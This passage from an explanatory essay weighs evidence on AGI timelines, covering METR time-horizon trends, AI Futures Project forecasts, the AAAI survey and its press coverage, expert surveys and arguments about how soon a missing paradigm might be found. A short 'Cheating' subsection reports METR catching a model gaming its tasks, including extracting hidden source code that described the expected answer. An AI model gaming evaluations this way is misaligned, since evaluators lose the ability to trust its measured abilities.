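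At those rates, models without reasoning would need more than four and a half years to gain what the leading models gain in two. If reasoning models count as a breakthrough, more than half of the recent pace depended on one. This comparison could overstate the gap, because companies moved most of their effort to reasoning models and might otherwise have improved the older kind faster. It could also understate the gap, because developers can train models without reasoning on text that reasoning models wrote.

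The effect of reasoning models on time horizons is harder to judge. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 models on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. A small improvement in a model can therefore move its horizon across this whole range. GPT-4 was near the bottom of the range and o1 was just above the top, so some of that tenfold increase may come from the choice of tasks. But Epoch's index, which doesn't measure tasks in human time, also began rising faster in 2024.

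New ideas need not cause a sudden jump. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had thought that much more reinforcement learning might produce an eight-hour horizon by August 2025. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he found only that the horizon's doubling time had fallen from about 185 days in 2024 to about 135. A forecaster looking at such a trend could easily miss that a new method was producing much of the growth.

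Smaller ideas contribute to AI progress all the time. In its work on combining benchmarks, Epoch estimated that better software cuts the training compute needed to reach the same ability about sixfold each year. This figure includes routine engineering as well as new ideas, so we can't tell from it how many breakthroughs the trend depends on.

The trend is still some evidence for optimists, because the field has found enough new ideas to keep progress going for seven years. But only one or two of those ideas were large, which is a small sample for predicting when the next large one will arrive.

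Some of the boost from reasoning models may also be temporary. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* argues that progress will probably slow in 2026 or 2027, when the cheap early growth in reinforcement learning that Ord described ends. This slowdown hasn't clearly happened yet. METR's November 2026 update found that horizons on tasks with checkable answers were still growing exponentially.

### How the AI Futures Project gets its dates

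In 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published AI 2027. In this detailed scenario, AI takes over all coding at leading companies and then becomes superintelligent during 2027.

The group's model first predicts when there will be an "automated coder", an AI so useful that a leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. It used METR's trend to estimate how much effective compute this would take. Effective compute is computing power adjusted for better algorithms, so halving the computing an AI needs counts the same as doubling the number of chips.

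The model therefore represents new ideas as extra computing. This works well for ideas that reduce the computing needed for training, but badly for the breakthroughs critics have in mind, which extra computing could not replace.

Forecasts also depend on the time horizon that an automated coder is assumed to need. The AI Futures Project reduced this from three years to one in its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). If the horizon doubles every four months, that change brings the date forward by about six months. Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because of this change.

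Forecasts also depend on the shape of the curve. METR accepts that there is a good argument that an AGI would have an infinite time horizon, since it could do tasks of any length that people can. Growth would then have to become faster than exponential at some point. If the next doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, all the remaining doublings, however many there are, would fit into 40 months. If each takes only 5% less time, the total is 80 months. There is very little data for choosing between such rates.

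Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, say that the method has "huge weaknesses" and that perhaps no finite horizon is enough for an automated coder. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up software engineers, by estimating how often the extra speed doubles. If engineers work 1.5 times as fast with AI, the extra speed is 0.5.

#### The forecasts of November 2026

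Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) sharply shortened their timelines in November, mainly because of METR's study of Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, they all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development by much. They define this as the point when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given a 50% chance of it arriving before 2029. The group also gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work, which would meet most definitions of AGI, will arrive before 2028.

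Their methods give a range of dates for it:

| What they extrapolate | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| AI's skill at choosing good research directions | July or September 2027 |
| How much staff say AI speeds up their work | mid-2028 |
| The share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI automates | late 2027 |
| The speedup from AI for each extra ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| The group's full model, keeping only runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

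These methods agree fairly well, but they aren't independent. Several rely on data from one company or on what its employees say, and all assume that recent progress can continue. For the public version of the study, Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's warning that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the speedup since then.

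Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that a research breakthrough could have started the recent speedup, although METR doesn't think a breakthrough could explain why it has lasted so long.

#### How well have these forecasts done?

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as in their scenario. If that pace continued, the events the scenario places in 2027 would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. In July 2026 they raised the figure to about 75%, which by the same arithmetic would move the range to roughly late summer 2027 to late 2028.

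In November, the group said that AI's contribution to the speed of research was five months ahead of the scenario. The comparison that showed progress behind the scenario was broader, covering many measures of progress. Even the most aggressive version of the group's own model, Kokotajlo's, had put the chance of such a large contribution by November below 4%.

Simple extrapolation has also produced forecasts that were too low. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, used the trend to predict a time horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours within weeks, and by March she had written in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that her forecast was much too conservative.

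### How reliable are the measurements?

METR says its January 2026 set of tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, because too few tasks are that long. Only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more had measured human times. The interval for Opus 4.6, from 5 to 66 hours, covers 3.7 doublings, or about 15 months of progress at the recent pace.

Nathan Witkin makes a broader attack in *Against the METR graph*, arguing that we can learn almost nothing of substance from the graph because the tasks are unrealistic and METR timed a small, biased sample of people. This probably goes too far, because if people were too slow on every task by the same proportion, every model's horizon would be too long by that proportion and the doubling time would not change. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, the forum writer ErnestScribbler (2026) tested many such errors.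 The errors could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction but changed the doubling time by less than 10%. He could not test whether METR had used more skilled people for the harder tasks, which could change the doubling time.

#### A higher bar for success

Horizons are much shorter when models have to succeed more reliably. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Using those two numbers to calculate k in the formula above gives a 95% horizon of about two minutes. That is a large extrapolation, and METR says it would need many more short tasks to measure high reliability properly.

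In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objects that a 50% success rate doesn't show whether a system is reliable, and he considers unreliability the main problem with generative AI. METR does find that the 80% horizon has grown at a similar rate to the 50% one. Marcus adds that the graph doesn't show how developers made the gains, and he credits code interpreters and other symbolic tools for many of them. He is right that the graph doesn't show the cause, but this means it also can't support his claim that the gains vindicate neurosymbolic AI.

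#### Cheating

Some models pass METR's tasks by cheating. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. On one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Counting such attempts as successes rather than failures makes the time horizon longer, and METR found that the result depended heavily on this choice and on how many attempts it caught. Cheating could also affect the trend if newer models are better at it.

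#### Real work

AI performs much worse on research inside AI companies than the benchmarks suggest. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam estimates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on real research tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. METR's trend would predict tasks of several hours at that success rate. Naam also argues that the gap is growing.

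Whether agents' time horizon is growing may depend on the success rate required. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that between March and October 2026 its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Fitting METR's type of curve to those four numbers gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and just over two hours in October, a doubling roughly every five months. The 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16. This calculation is crude, but it suggests that OpenAI's agents got much better at succeeding some of the time on long tasks without becoming much more reliable on short ones.

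### What would a stall look like?

If current methods lacked an essential idea, progress might slow even while companies kept adding computing power as fast as before. If they were adding it more slowly, a shortage of chips or money could explain the slowdown instead.

A general stall would probably show up in Epoch's index fairly soon. If the pace fell from 14 points a year to 6, the pace for models without reasoning, the best score would be 8 points below the trend after a year. That gap is much larger than the uncertainty for a typical model such as o3, whose score is probably between 145 and 149. METR's January tasks would be less useful, because a year without progress could fall within the uncertainty interval for Opus 4.6. Longer tasks should make a stall easier to detect.

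A missing idea might also affect only some kinds of work. If the missing idea were continual learning, models might keep improving at tasks that a newcomer can do but stop improving at jobs that take months of experience. METR would have trouble detecting this because it deliberately uses tasks that need little background knowledge. The time horizon it measures could keep doubling while companies still needed experienced staff.

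METR has started to test more open-ended work, and its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), includes tasks that require judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). In another, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. One would expect such weaknesses if current methods work mainly where a computer can check the answer. But to show that progress had stalled, METR would have to find that several new generations of models did no better on the same tasks.

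## What do researchers and forecasters say when asked?

Trends can't show whether AGI needs a breakthrough, so people often turn to surveys of experts. The figure they quote most is 76%, supposedly the share of AI researchers who think scaling won't lead to AGI. It comes from a report published in March by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025).

### What the 76% answered

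In a survey by AAAI, 76% of respondents said that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI. The survey was open to the whole AAAI community, and 475 people took part. Of these, 67% worked mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research. About 20% were students, and just over half were in North America.

Probably far fewer than 475 researchers answered this question, although many accounts say that 76% of 475 chose "unlikely" or "very unlikely". The report covers 17 topics, and respondents chose which ones to answer questions about. About 55% answered the questions on reasoning, 36% answered those for Brooks's chapter, *AI Perception vs. Reality*, and 31% answered those on embodied AI (AI with a physical body, such as a robot). Press accounts don't give the share for AGI. If it was between 31% and 55%, then about 150 to 260 people answered, and 110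 to 200 of them chose "unlikely" or "very unlikely".

Brooks warns that people who choose a topic may differ from those who skip it. It is hard to say which way this would skew the result for AGI, since the topic could attract both people excited about it and people tired of hearing about it.

The answer is also weaker than it sounds. A person who gives scaling a 20% chance of producing AGI would reasonably call it "unlikely", and 20% is a lot for something so important. The question also doesn't mention ordinary improvements, so people who expect scaling to produce AGI when combined with them could choose "unlikely" too. AAAI takes the result as a sign of doubt about whether current machine learning paradigms are sufficient, which is a different question from whether scaling alone is. The 76% is better read as a rough upper limit on the share of respondents who thought AGI needs a breakthrough.

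The questions on reasoning came closer to testing whether researchers think an idea is missing. Respondents estimated how much of human-level reasoning would have to come from symbolic methods, which follow explicit rules, and about 62% said at least half. This suggests that many of them thought human-level reasoning would take something quite different from a large neural network. But AAAI has a long history of work on symbolic methods, so its members may favour them more than other AI researchers do. GPT-6 Astra, which is a neural network, has also since solved nearly all of FrontierMath's hardest problems, although models like it can write and run ordinary programs, which follow explicit rules too.

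The survey is also getting old. AAAI's panel worked on the report between summer 2024 and spring 2025, when reasoning models were new and GPT-5 did not exist. Nobody seems to have put the same question to a similar group since. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) asked 350 experts a related question, and 64% said that poorer countries would benefit meaningfully only if developers moved away from models that need enormous amounts of data, energy and computing. But someone can hold that view and still think those models will reach AGI.

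### How "unlikely" became "dead end"

Reporters quickly made the result sound stronger. *Billions of Dollars Down the Drain?* (Ticong, 2025) had a headline claiming that 76% of AI researchers consider AGI an "unrealistic goal". The question was about one way of reaching AGI, not whether AGI is realistic. The article adds that the researchers meant AGI built with existing transformer-based technology, but the headline omits this.

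In *Majority of AI Researchers Say Tech Industry Is Pouring Billions Into a Dead End*, Landymore reasons that scaling must be a dead end because the companies' goal is AGI and scaling probably won't get them there. This doesn't follow, because larger models could be necessary for AGI even if they are not enough. For example, the missing piece might be a method of continual learning that works only when added to a very large model.

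Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* attributes the phrase "dead end" to the respondents and says most of them believe technology companies have reached one. It also replaces "current AI approaches" with "large language models". Gizmodo's *AI Experts Say We’re on the Wrong Path to Achieving Human-Like AI* replaces "unlikely" with a flat statement that scaling will not be enough, though it also quotes AAAI's summary of the answers on AGI as "cautious yet forward-moving". Barfield (2025), in *Startups and academics clash*, for the news agency AFP, stays much closer to the original, saying that over three-quarters thought scaling was unlikely to produce AGI.

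To support its account, Live Science also cites the finding that 79% of respondents said perceptions of AI's abilities don't match reality. That figure covers only the people who answered Brooks's questions, and they could have meant that perceptions are too high or too low. Most probably meant too high, since 74% said hype was driving the direction of research. But Henry Kautz, who chaired the chapter on factual accuracy, told Gizmodo that most of the public and most scientists, including AI researchers, underestimate the best systems. He thinks perceptions lag a year or two behind the technology.

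Some respondents told Live Science that companies were struggling to make progress and that the rumoured GPT-5 had not yet appeared. OpenAI released it in August 2025.

### When do they expect AGI?

AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, asks them when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that the median answer moved from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey. The second survey, about 14 months after the first, had 2,778 respondents instead of 738 and drew on six conferences and journals instead of two, but AI Impacts found that people from the old and new sources had similar opinions. The change is more likely due to the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 between the two surveys. In a later AI Impacts survey, the date moved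 earlier again, to 2042.

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how to make forecasts more accurate, surveys a panel of AI experts, as well as superforecasters, who have excellent records of predicting mostly near-term events. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports the results. Anyone can submit a forecast on the website Metaculus, and over 1,800 people have done so for each of its two main questions on AGI.

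These groups are predicting different things:

| Who and when | What has to happen | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | 2047 |
| FRI experts, spring 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AI beats the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
| FRI superforecasters, spring 2026 | The same | 2047, on the same condition |
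| Metaculus, "general AI", July 2026 | One system passes a two-hour Turing test, does well on exam and programming questions, and can assemble a model car using a robot | October 2032 |
| Metaculus, "weakly general AI", July 2026 | One system passes an easier Turing test, does well on school mathematics and language puzzles, and learns an old Atari game | August 2028 |

In a Turing test, a judge talks to a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which.

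AI Impacts uses the most demanding definition, which includes plumbing and surgery and requires machines to be cheaper than people as well as better. Someone who expects machines to meet it in 2047 might expect AGI, meaning a system that can do nearly all cognitive work, several years earlier. FRI's definition is closer to AGI in that sense, though it requires AI to beat excellent professionals in every occupation, not just nearly all.

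FRI's date of 2050 is conditional on AGI arriving by 2100, which the median expert thought 80% likely. If AGI does arrive by then, the experts put the chance that it comes by 2050 at 50%, so their overall chance of AGI by 2050 is about 40% (0.8 × 0.5). On these forecasts, AGI becomes more likely than not only after 2050. This estimate is rough because it combines the medians of two separate answers.

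Differences in definitions explain only some of the gap between Metaculus and the others. The Metaculus "general AI" question requires a robot, which makes the test harder than one of purely cognitive work, but its other requirements are much easier than outperforming excellent lawyers and engineers. Metaculus forecasters are also volunteers who may follow AI news more closely than the average researcher or be more excited about it.

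In autumn 2023, Imagining the Digital Future's *Thoughts on Artificial General Intelligence* asked 231 experts whether there would be scientific consensus by 2040 that AGI had been achieved. 49% called this unlikely and 45% likely. But consensus may take longer than AGI itself, because people can disagree about whether the same models qualify. Jensen Huang, for example, says AGI has already arrived, and many researchers disagree.

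### Can AGI be near if scaling is not enough?

Most researchers in the AAAI survey doubt that current approaches will scale to AGI. At first, this seems to conflict with these dates, since so many researchers expect AGI by about 2050.

The researchers probably expect somebody to find what is missing. The AI Impacts question doesn't restrict how machines get their abilities, so its respondents could allow for new methods. The AAAI report came out in 2025, 22 years before 2047, and the deep learning boom, the transformer and reasoning models all arrived in the 22 years before the report.

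Suppose a researcher thinks scaling has a 20% chance of producing AGI by 2047, and that if it fails, there is a 50% chance someone will find another way by then. Her overall chance of AGI by 2047 is 20% plus half of the remaining 80%, or 60%. She would answer "unlikely" in the AAAI survey and give a date before 2047 in the AI Impacts survey.

Many real researchers probably think this way. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 4,260 AI researchers in mid-2024. About 51% agreed that AGI "is inevitable", 24% disagreed and 25% did neither. If these people had also answered AAAI's question and 76% had doubted scaling, at least 27% would have had to both doubt scaling and think AGI inevitable, because 51% and 76% add up to 127%. The two surveys asked different people, so this is only an illustration. Respondents could also call AGI inevitable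 without expecting it soon, and they had to decide for themselves what AGI meant.

Demis Hassabis expects AGI within two to three years, although he thinks there is about an even chance that a big idea is still missing.

Sam Altman was similarly optimistic before he bet on a new architecture. In February 2025, according to Barfield, he wrote that systems that "start to point to AGI" were coming into view.

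### Who gets asked, and what they have to gain

Part of the disagreement between companies and universities may come from where people choose to work. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directs an AI programme at Cambridge University, told Barfield that people who are very optimistic about current techniques are more likely to join the companies developing them. If so, a survey of company researchers would find more confidence in scaling than a survey of academics, even if both groups had seen the same evidence. AAAI's sample is two-thirds academic, so this could have raised its 76% figure.

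Academics may also know less about the latest systems, because companies keep many of their methods secret. But O'Donovan and colleagues found that researchers in firms were more likely than those in universities to name hype as their greatest worry about AI (7% versus 4%). Both shares are small, but they show that at least some people inside the industry doubt its claims.

Executives raising billions for data centres also have a strong financial reason to say that AGI is near. Kristian Kersting, an AI researcher at the Technical University of Darmstadt, says that companies have "made these big investments, and they have to pay off". Hassabis's statement that a big idea may be missing is more informative because it does little to help him sell current models.

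Sceptics have interests too, and several of the best-known run companies that sell an alternative to scaling. Francesca Rossi, who led the AAAI study as the society's president, works at IBM. She tells Brodsky in *Beyond big models*, an article on IBM's website, that AI needs structured reasoning as well as neural networks, and IBM has a research project that combines the two. Her job doesn't make her wrong, and the survey's respondents were free to disagree with her. But if we discount Altman's optimism because of his job, we should treat her view with similar care.

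Surveys also miss the people who don't reply. O'Donovan and colleagues emailed 99,516 authors of AI papers and received usable answers from 4,260, or about 4%. They acknowledge that the people who replied are unlikely to be perfectly representative. But because they contacted a random selection of authors, it is easier to judge who is missing than in a survey open to a whole society.

### How the question changes the answer

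A small change in a question's wording can move the expected date by decades. In its 2023 survey, AI Impacts asked one group when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and the median answer was 2047. It asked another group the same question about every occupation, and the median answer was 2116.

An occupation is largely a collection of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. People apparently imagine something different when they think about a whole job, perhaps a surgeon or a priest rather than a list of tasks. The 69-year gap between the forecasts for tasks and for occupations is far larger than the three-year gap between FRI's experts and its superforecasters. The popular claim that researchers expect AGI by mid-century therefore depends heavily on AI Impacts' question about tasks.

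O'Donovan and colleagues object to this kind of survey altogether, arguing that it treats researchers as people with special knowledge of the future and hides how uncertain and divided they are. They also point out that an organisation focused on existential risk runs the AI Impacts series. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* similarly suggests that the 2023 survey may have been biased towards alarm. Such bias matters more for the survey's questions about human extinction than for its dates, but the point about hidden disagreement applies to both. A median can suggest a consensus that doesn't exist. In FRI's 2025 survey, a quarter of the experts gave an 81% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famously hard mathematics problems, by 2040, while another quarter gave only 30%.

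FRI's questions can also be hard to interpret. The forum post *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s…* criticises a question about how fast AI will have progressed by the end of 2030. The question asked panel members what percentage of the panel would eventually choose each of several scenarios, but FRI reported the answers as the probability of each scenario. Two people who expect 30% of the panel to choose the slow scenario would both answer 30%, even if one is almost certain of it and the other barely confident, so their answers don't show how likely either thinks slow progress is. This criticism doesn't apply directly to FRI's AGI forecast, which does give a probability, but that forecast also depends on what the panel will agree about later.

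### How good are experts at predicting AI?

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes that nobody has a track record of predicting AGI, because forecasters can't check their dates until it arrives. The nearest substitute is their record on smaller advances, where they have often underestimated progress.

In a tournament that FRI ran in 2022, the experts gave an 8.6% chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance. AI systems did it in July 2025. One such miss proves little, because even good forecasters sometimes see unlikely events happen, but both groups also underestimated progress on several other benchmarks. In 2026 FRI said in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* that recent results suggest its median expert is still substantially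 underestimating progress.

This is a good reason to think AGI may come earlier than the FRI panel expects, but it doesn't show how much earlier. Benchmarks mostly measure work that a computer can check, so an expert could be badly wrong about mathematics competitions and still be roughly right about when AI will be able to run a company.

It is an even weaker reason to dismiss the belief that current methods are missing something. If reasoning models count as a new idea, anyone who doubted in 2022 that AI could win Olympiad gold without a new idea was right, even if they got the date wrong.

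## If a new idea is needed, how long would it take to find?

Someone can be sure that current methods lack an essential idea without knowing whether it will take two years or fifty to find. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, argues in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* that the wait will probably be too short to matter much. Most people who expect AGI soon deny that an idea is missing, but Alexander accepts it for the sake of argument, so his case should hold even if Marcus is right. Marcus had answered "Probably so" in *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?*, a reply to an earlier essay by Alexander.

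### Alexander's argument

In the past, Alexander says, new paradigms helped because they let scaling continue after an old method had stopped turning extra computing power into better results. LLMs still improve with scale, so he expects events to go like this:

1. While scaling works, the leading laboratories won't risk switching to another method.
2. If it stops working, they will spend a few confused months trying proposals they already have.
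3. One of the proposals will work, and progress will continue from the level LLMs had reached, at about the same rate.

If he is right, extending the current trend gives roughly the right date for AGI even if LLMs themselves never get there.

Alexander also estimates the wait with Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that whatever has lasted a certain time will probably last about as long again. If *a* years have passed since the last big idea, the chance that the next one takes more than *t* further years is a / (a + t). The transformer is nine years old, so the chance of waiting more than nine years for an equally big idea is 9/18, or 50%. The chance of waiting more than three years is 9/12, or 75%, which leaves a one-in-four chance of finding one by about 2029. For an idea as big as deep learning, which he dates to 2010, there is a one-in-four chance of finding one within about five years.

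The rule uses only one past event, so the estimate depends on which event one picks. Reasoning models arrived two years ago, which gives an even chance of something comparable within two years. The multi-layer perceptron, an early neural network with several layers, dates from 1967, which gives 59 years. The estimate also grows the longer nothing new arrives. If nothing has replaced the transformer by 2035, the estimate will be another 18 years. Alexander treats the rule's estimate as an upper bound, because the number of AI researchers has grown very fast and AI should increasingly help them.

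### Do the laboratories have a replacement ready?

The leading laboratories are less committed to one method than Alexander suggests. The publication Transformer reports that even the companies that pursue scaling most aggressively are looking for alternatives. DeepMind announced at the start of 2025 that it would build large models that simulate the world, and OpenAI recently hired Noam Shazeer, a co-author of the original transformer paper, to study new designs. The start-ups described earlier have together raised more than $6 billion.

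This supports Alexander's conclusion in one way, since the search doesn't have to wait for scaling to fail. But it also makes it less likely that a good replacement is easy to find, because a company with a billion dollars and a strong reason to outdo OpenAI might have shown one by now. Several of these companies are less than two years old, so the lack of a result is only weak evidence.

Reasoning models are the best precedent for a quick switch to a new method. They were built from older techniques, so the method was already available when larger pretraining runs began to disappoint people.

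The perceptron is a much worse precedent. The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt designed this brain-inspired learning program in the late 1950s, and the *New York Times* described it as the embryo of a computer that would walk, talk and reproduce itself. By 1971 most of the field had moved to hand-written rules. Researchers worked out how to train networks with many layers in the 1970s and 1980s, but most people didn't recognise that this was the right approach. Such networks became the main approach in AI only in the 2010s, when there was enough data and computing power to show how well they worked.

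Today's laboratories could test a forgotten idea far more quickly than earlier ones could, if it needs only computing power. An idea that needs a new kind of data would take longer to test. For example, before training a system on years of experience in an office, someone would have to record that experience.

### Would the new method start where LLMs stopped?

Alexander's third step is the most doubtful. After a stall, companies would keep using their old models. If the new method started far below them, the best available AI would stay at about the same level until the new method caught up. The total delay is therefore the time to find the idea plus the time to catch up, and Alexander assumes that catching up takes almost no time.

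That is reasonable if the idea adds something to LLMs. A continual learning method that worked on an existing model would start with everything the model had already learned. Reasoning models built on existing LLMs in this way, and Khoja and Hiscott expect the next breakthrough to do the same.

It is much less reasonable if the idea replaces LLMs, as LeCun and Silver intend. Oliver Cameron compares current world models to GPT-2, which was released in 2019. Language models took seven years to get from GPT-2 to GPT-6 Astra. A new method might progress faster because the chips and engineers are already there. If it were three times as fast, which is a guess, it would still need more than two years.

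Alexander replies that most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT went into scaling up, which companies have now done. If somebody invents a new paradigm in 2030, any leading laboratory could immediately give it enough computing power to train a network the size of a human brain. But companies also spent those years collecting data and learning to train models on human ratings, and a different method might need different data and training techniques. It could also cost more to run. A company can serve millions of people with one set of frozen weights, while a system that kept learning from each customer might need a separate set for each.

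Starting from nothing doesn't always mean a long delay. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go by starting with random moves, without seeing any human games. After three days of training, it won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. But few kinds of work allow the unlimited practice that board games do.

There is also little reason to expect progress to continue at the old rate. Byrnes thinks the right algorithm could be far more efficient than an LLM, in which case progress might be much faster. The next section discusses the consequences for safety. A method that depended on slow practice in the physical world might improve more slowly. Alexander's argument therefore works well for someone who thinks LLMs lack one component, but much less well for someone who thinks they are the wrong design.

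### Why the wait could be long

LLMs are also the main reason many people expect AGI soon. The median date in the AI Impacts surveys moved 13 years earlier after ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out. If LLMs fall short of AGI, forecasters should undo at least some of that change. That would show that a system can write essays and win mathematics medals without being close to AGI, so the next impressive system might not be close either.

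Some of the problems are also old. The psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described catastrophic forgetting in 1989, and researchers are still working on it. Neuroscientists have studied the brain for more than a century without working out how people learn so much from so little. The few months of confusion that Alexander suggests seem very optimistic for problems like these.

But if progress stalled, researchers would still have far more computing power than they had in 1989. One rough estimate is that a human brain performs 10^15 operations a second, or about 10^24 over 30 years. The fastest supercomputers of 1989 would have needed millions of years to perform that many, while GPT-4's training used about 20 times as many. If an algorithm has to run at roughly this scale before anyone can see that it works, researchers could not have found it by experiment until recently, and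 decades of failure are weak evidence that they will fail in the next ten years. However, estimates of the brain's computing vary enormously, and if developing AGI also requires some equivalent of evolution, it could take far more computation.

The history of LLMs partly supports each side. OpenAI released the first GPT in 2018, when few people outside the field had heard of language models, and seven years later AI systems reached gold-medal level at the Mathematical Olympiad. A new method could therefore go from obscurity to great importance in less than a decade. Yet on most strict definitions LLMs are still not AGI after eight years, despite more funding than any earlier AI method. Someone who expects a replacement to be invented in 2030 and to become AGI in 2032 assumes it will develop much faster than LLMs did.

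### A simple model of the wait

Suppose AGI needs two more ideas, and that big ideas arrive at random, one every four years on average. Let *m* be the average number of ideas in a given period. Over five years, m = 5/4 = 1.25. The chance that at least two arrive is:

1 − e^(−m) × (1 + m)

Suppose AGI needs two new ideas, and such ideas arrive independently at random, one every four years on average. The chance of finding both within five years is then about 36%. If ideas arrive every two years on average, the chance is about 71%. If AGI needs only one idea, the chance is about 71% at the slower rate and 92% at the faster one.

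All the inputs are guesses, including the number of missing ideas and how often new ones arrive. The model also assumes that every big idea is one that AGI needs. If only half of them are, the useful ones arrive every eight years instead of every four, and the chance of getting two in five years falls from 36% to 13%. Ideas also take time to develop. If turning the second idea into AGI takes two years, both have to arrive within the first three, and the chance of that is about 17% even if a useful idea arrives every four years.

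Uncertainty about whether anything is missing shortens the expected wait. Hassabis gives a roughly 50% chance that one or two big ideas are still needed. Splitting that half evenly between one idea and two, and using the four-year average for each idea, gives about a 77% chance of having every necessary idea within five years. Most of this comes from the 50% chance that nothing is missing. Someone certain that two ideas are needed should expect a much longer wait than Hassabis does, even if they agree about how fast the field finds ideas.

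#### How often have big ideas arrived?

The obvious way to estimate the rate is to count past ideas, but people disagree about which ones to include. The table combines Alexander's six landmarks with five other candidates.

| Date | Idea | On Alexander's list? |
|---|---|---|
| 1950s | Neural networks | Yes |
| 1967 | Multi-layer perceptron | Yes |
| 2010 | Modern deep learning | Yes |
| 2013 | Deep reinforcement learning, which learned Atari games from the screen | No |
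| 2014 | Attention, which lets a network pick out the relevant parts of its input | No |
| 2014 | Generative adversarial networks, in which two networks compete to make and detect fake images | No |
| 2015 | Residual networks, whose shortcuts between layers allow much deeper networks | No |
| 2017 | Transformer | Yes |
| 2020 | Diffusion models, which make images by gradually removing noise | No |
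| 2022 | Chatbots trained on human feedback | Yes |
| 2024 | Reasoning models | Yes |

The date of a breakthrough is debatable, because an idea can appear years before it becomes well known. Researchers had published a method for training deep networks on human feedback by 2017, five years before ChatGPT made it famous, and diffusion models go back to 2015. If a breakthrough dates from its first publication, the one AGI needs may already have happened.

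Here is what different ways of counting imply for the next five years:

| What counts | Average gap | Chance of at least one | Chance of at least two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only deep learning and the transformer, since 1967 | 29.5 years | 16% | 1% |
| Alexander's four ideas since 1967 | 14.8 years | 29% | 5% |
| Alexander's three ideas after 2010 | 5.3 years | 61% | 24% |
| The same three plus deep learning itself | 4 years | 71% | 36% |
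| All eight ideas after 2010 | 2 years | 92% | 71% |

The chance of getting two ideas in five years ranges from 1% to 71%, even though all the rows are based on the same history. Counting deep learning itself in a period that begins with it is slightly unfair, but doing so raises the chance from 24% to 36%.

The lower rows are relevant if AGI needs an addition the size of reasoning models, and the top row if it needs a change as big as deep learning. The top row is probably too pessimistic, because it includes decades when few people worked on neural networks and computers were slow.

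The rate could also change. Alexander thinks growth in the number of researchers will at least make up for ideas becoming harder to find. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites some evidence for both trends. Staff numbers at leading AI companies grew an estimated two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, while research on industries from agriculture to semiconductors has found that steady progress requires more and more research effort. Staff numbers can't triple every year for long, so growth in research effort will eventually slow unless AI does the work of additional researchers.

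### Two cases from nuclear physics

On 11 September 1933, Ernest Rutherford, the physicist who discovered the atomic nucleus, said in a speech that anyone who hoped to get power from transforming atoms was talking "moonshine". Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in London, read about the speech in the newspaper. Soon afterwards, while crossing a street, he thought of the nuclear chain reaction. If an atom hit by one neutron released two neutrons, those could hit two more atoms, and the reaction would keep growing.

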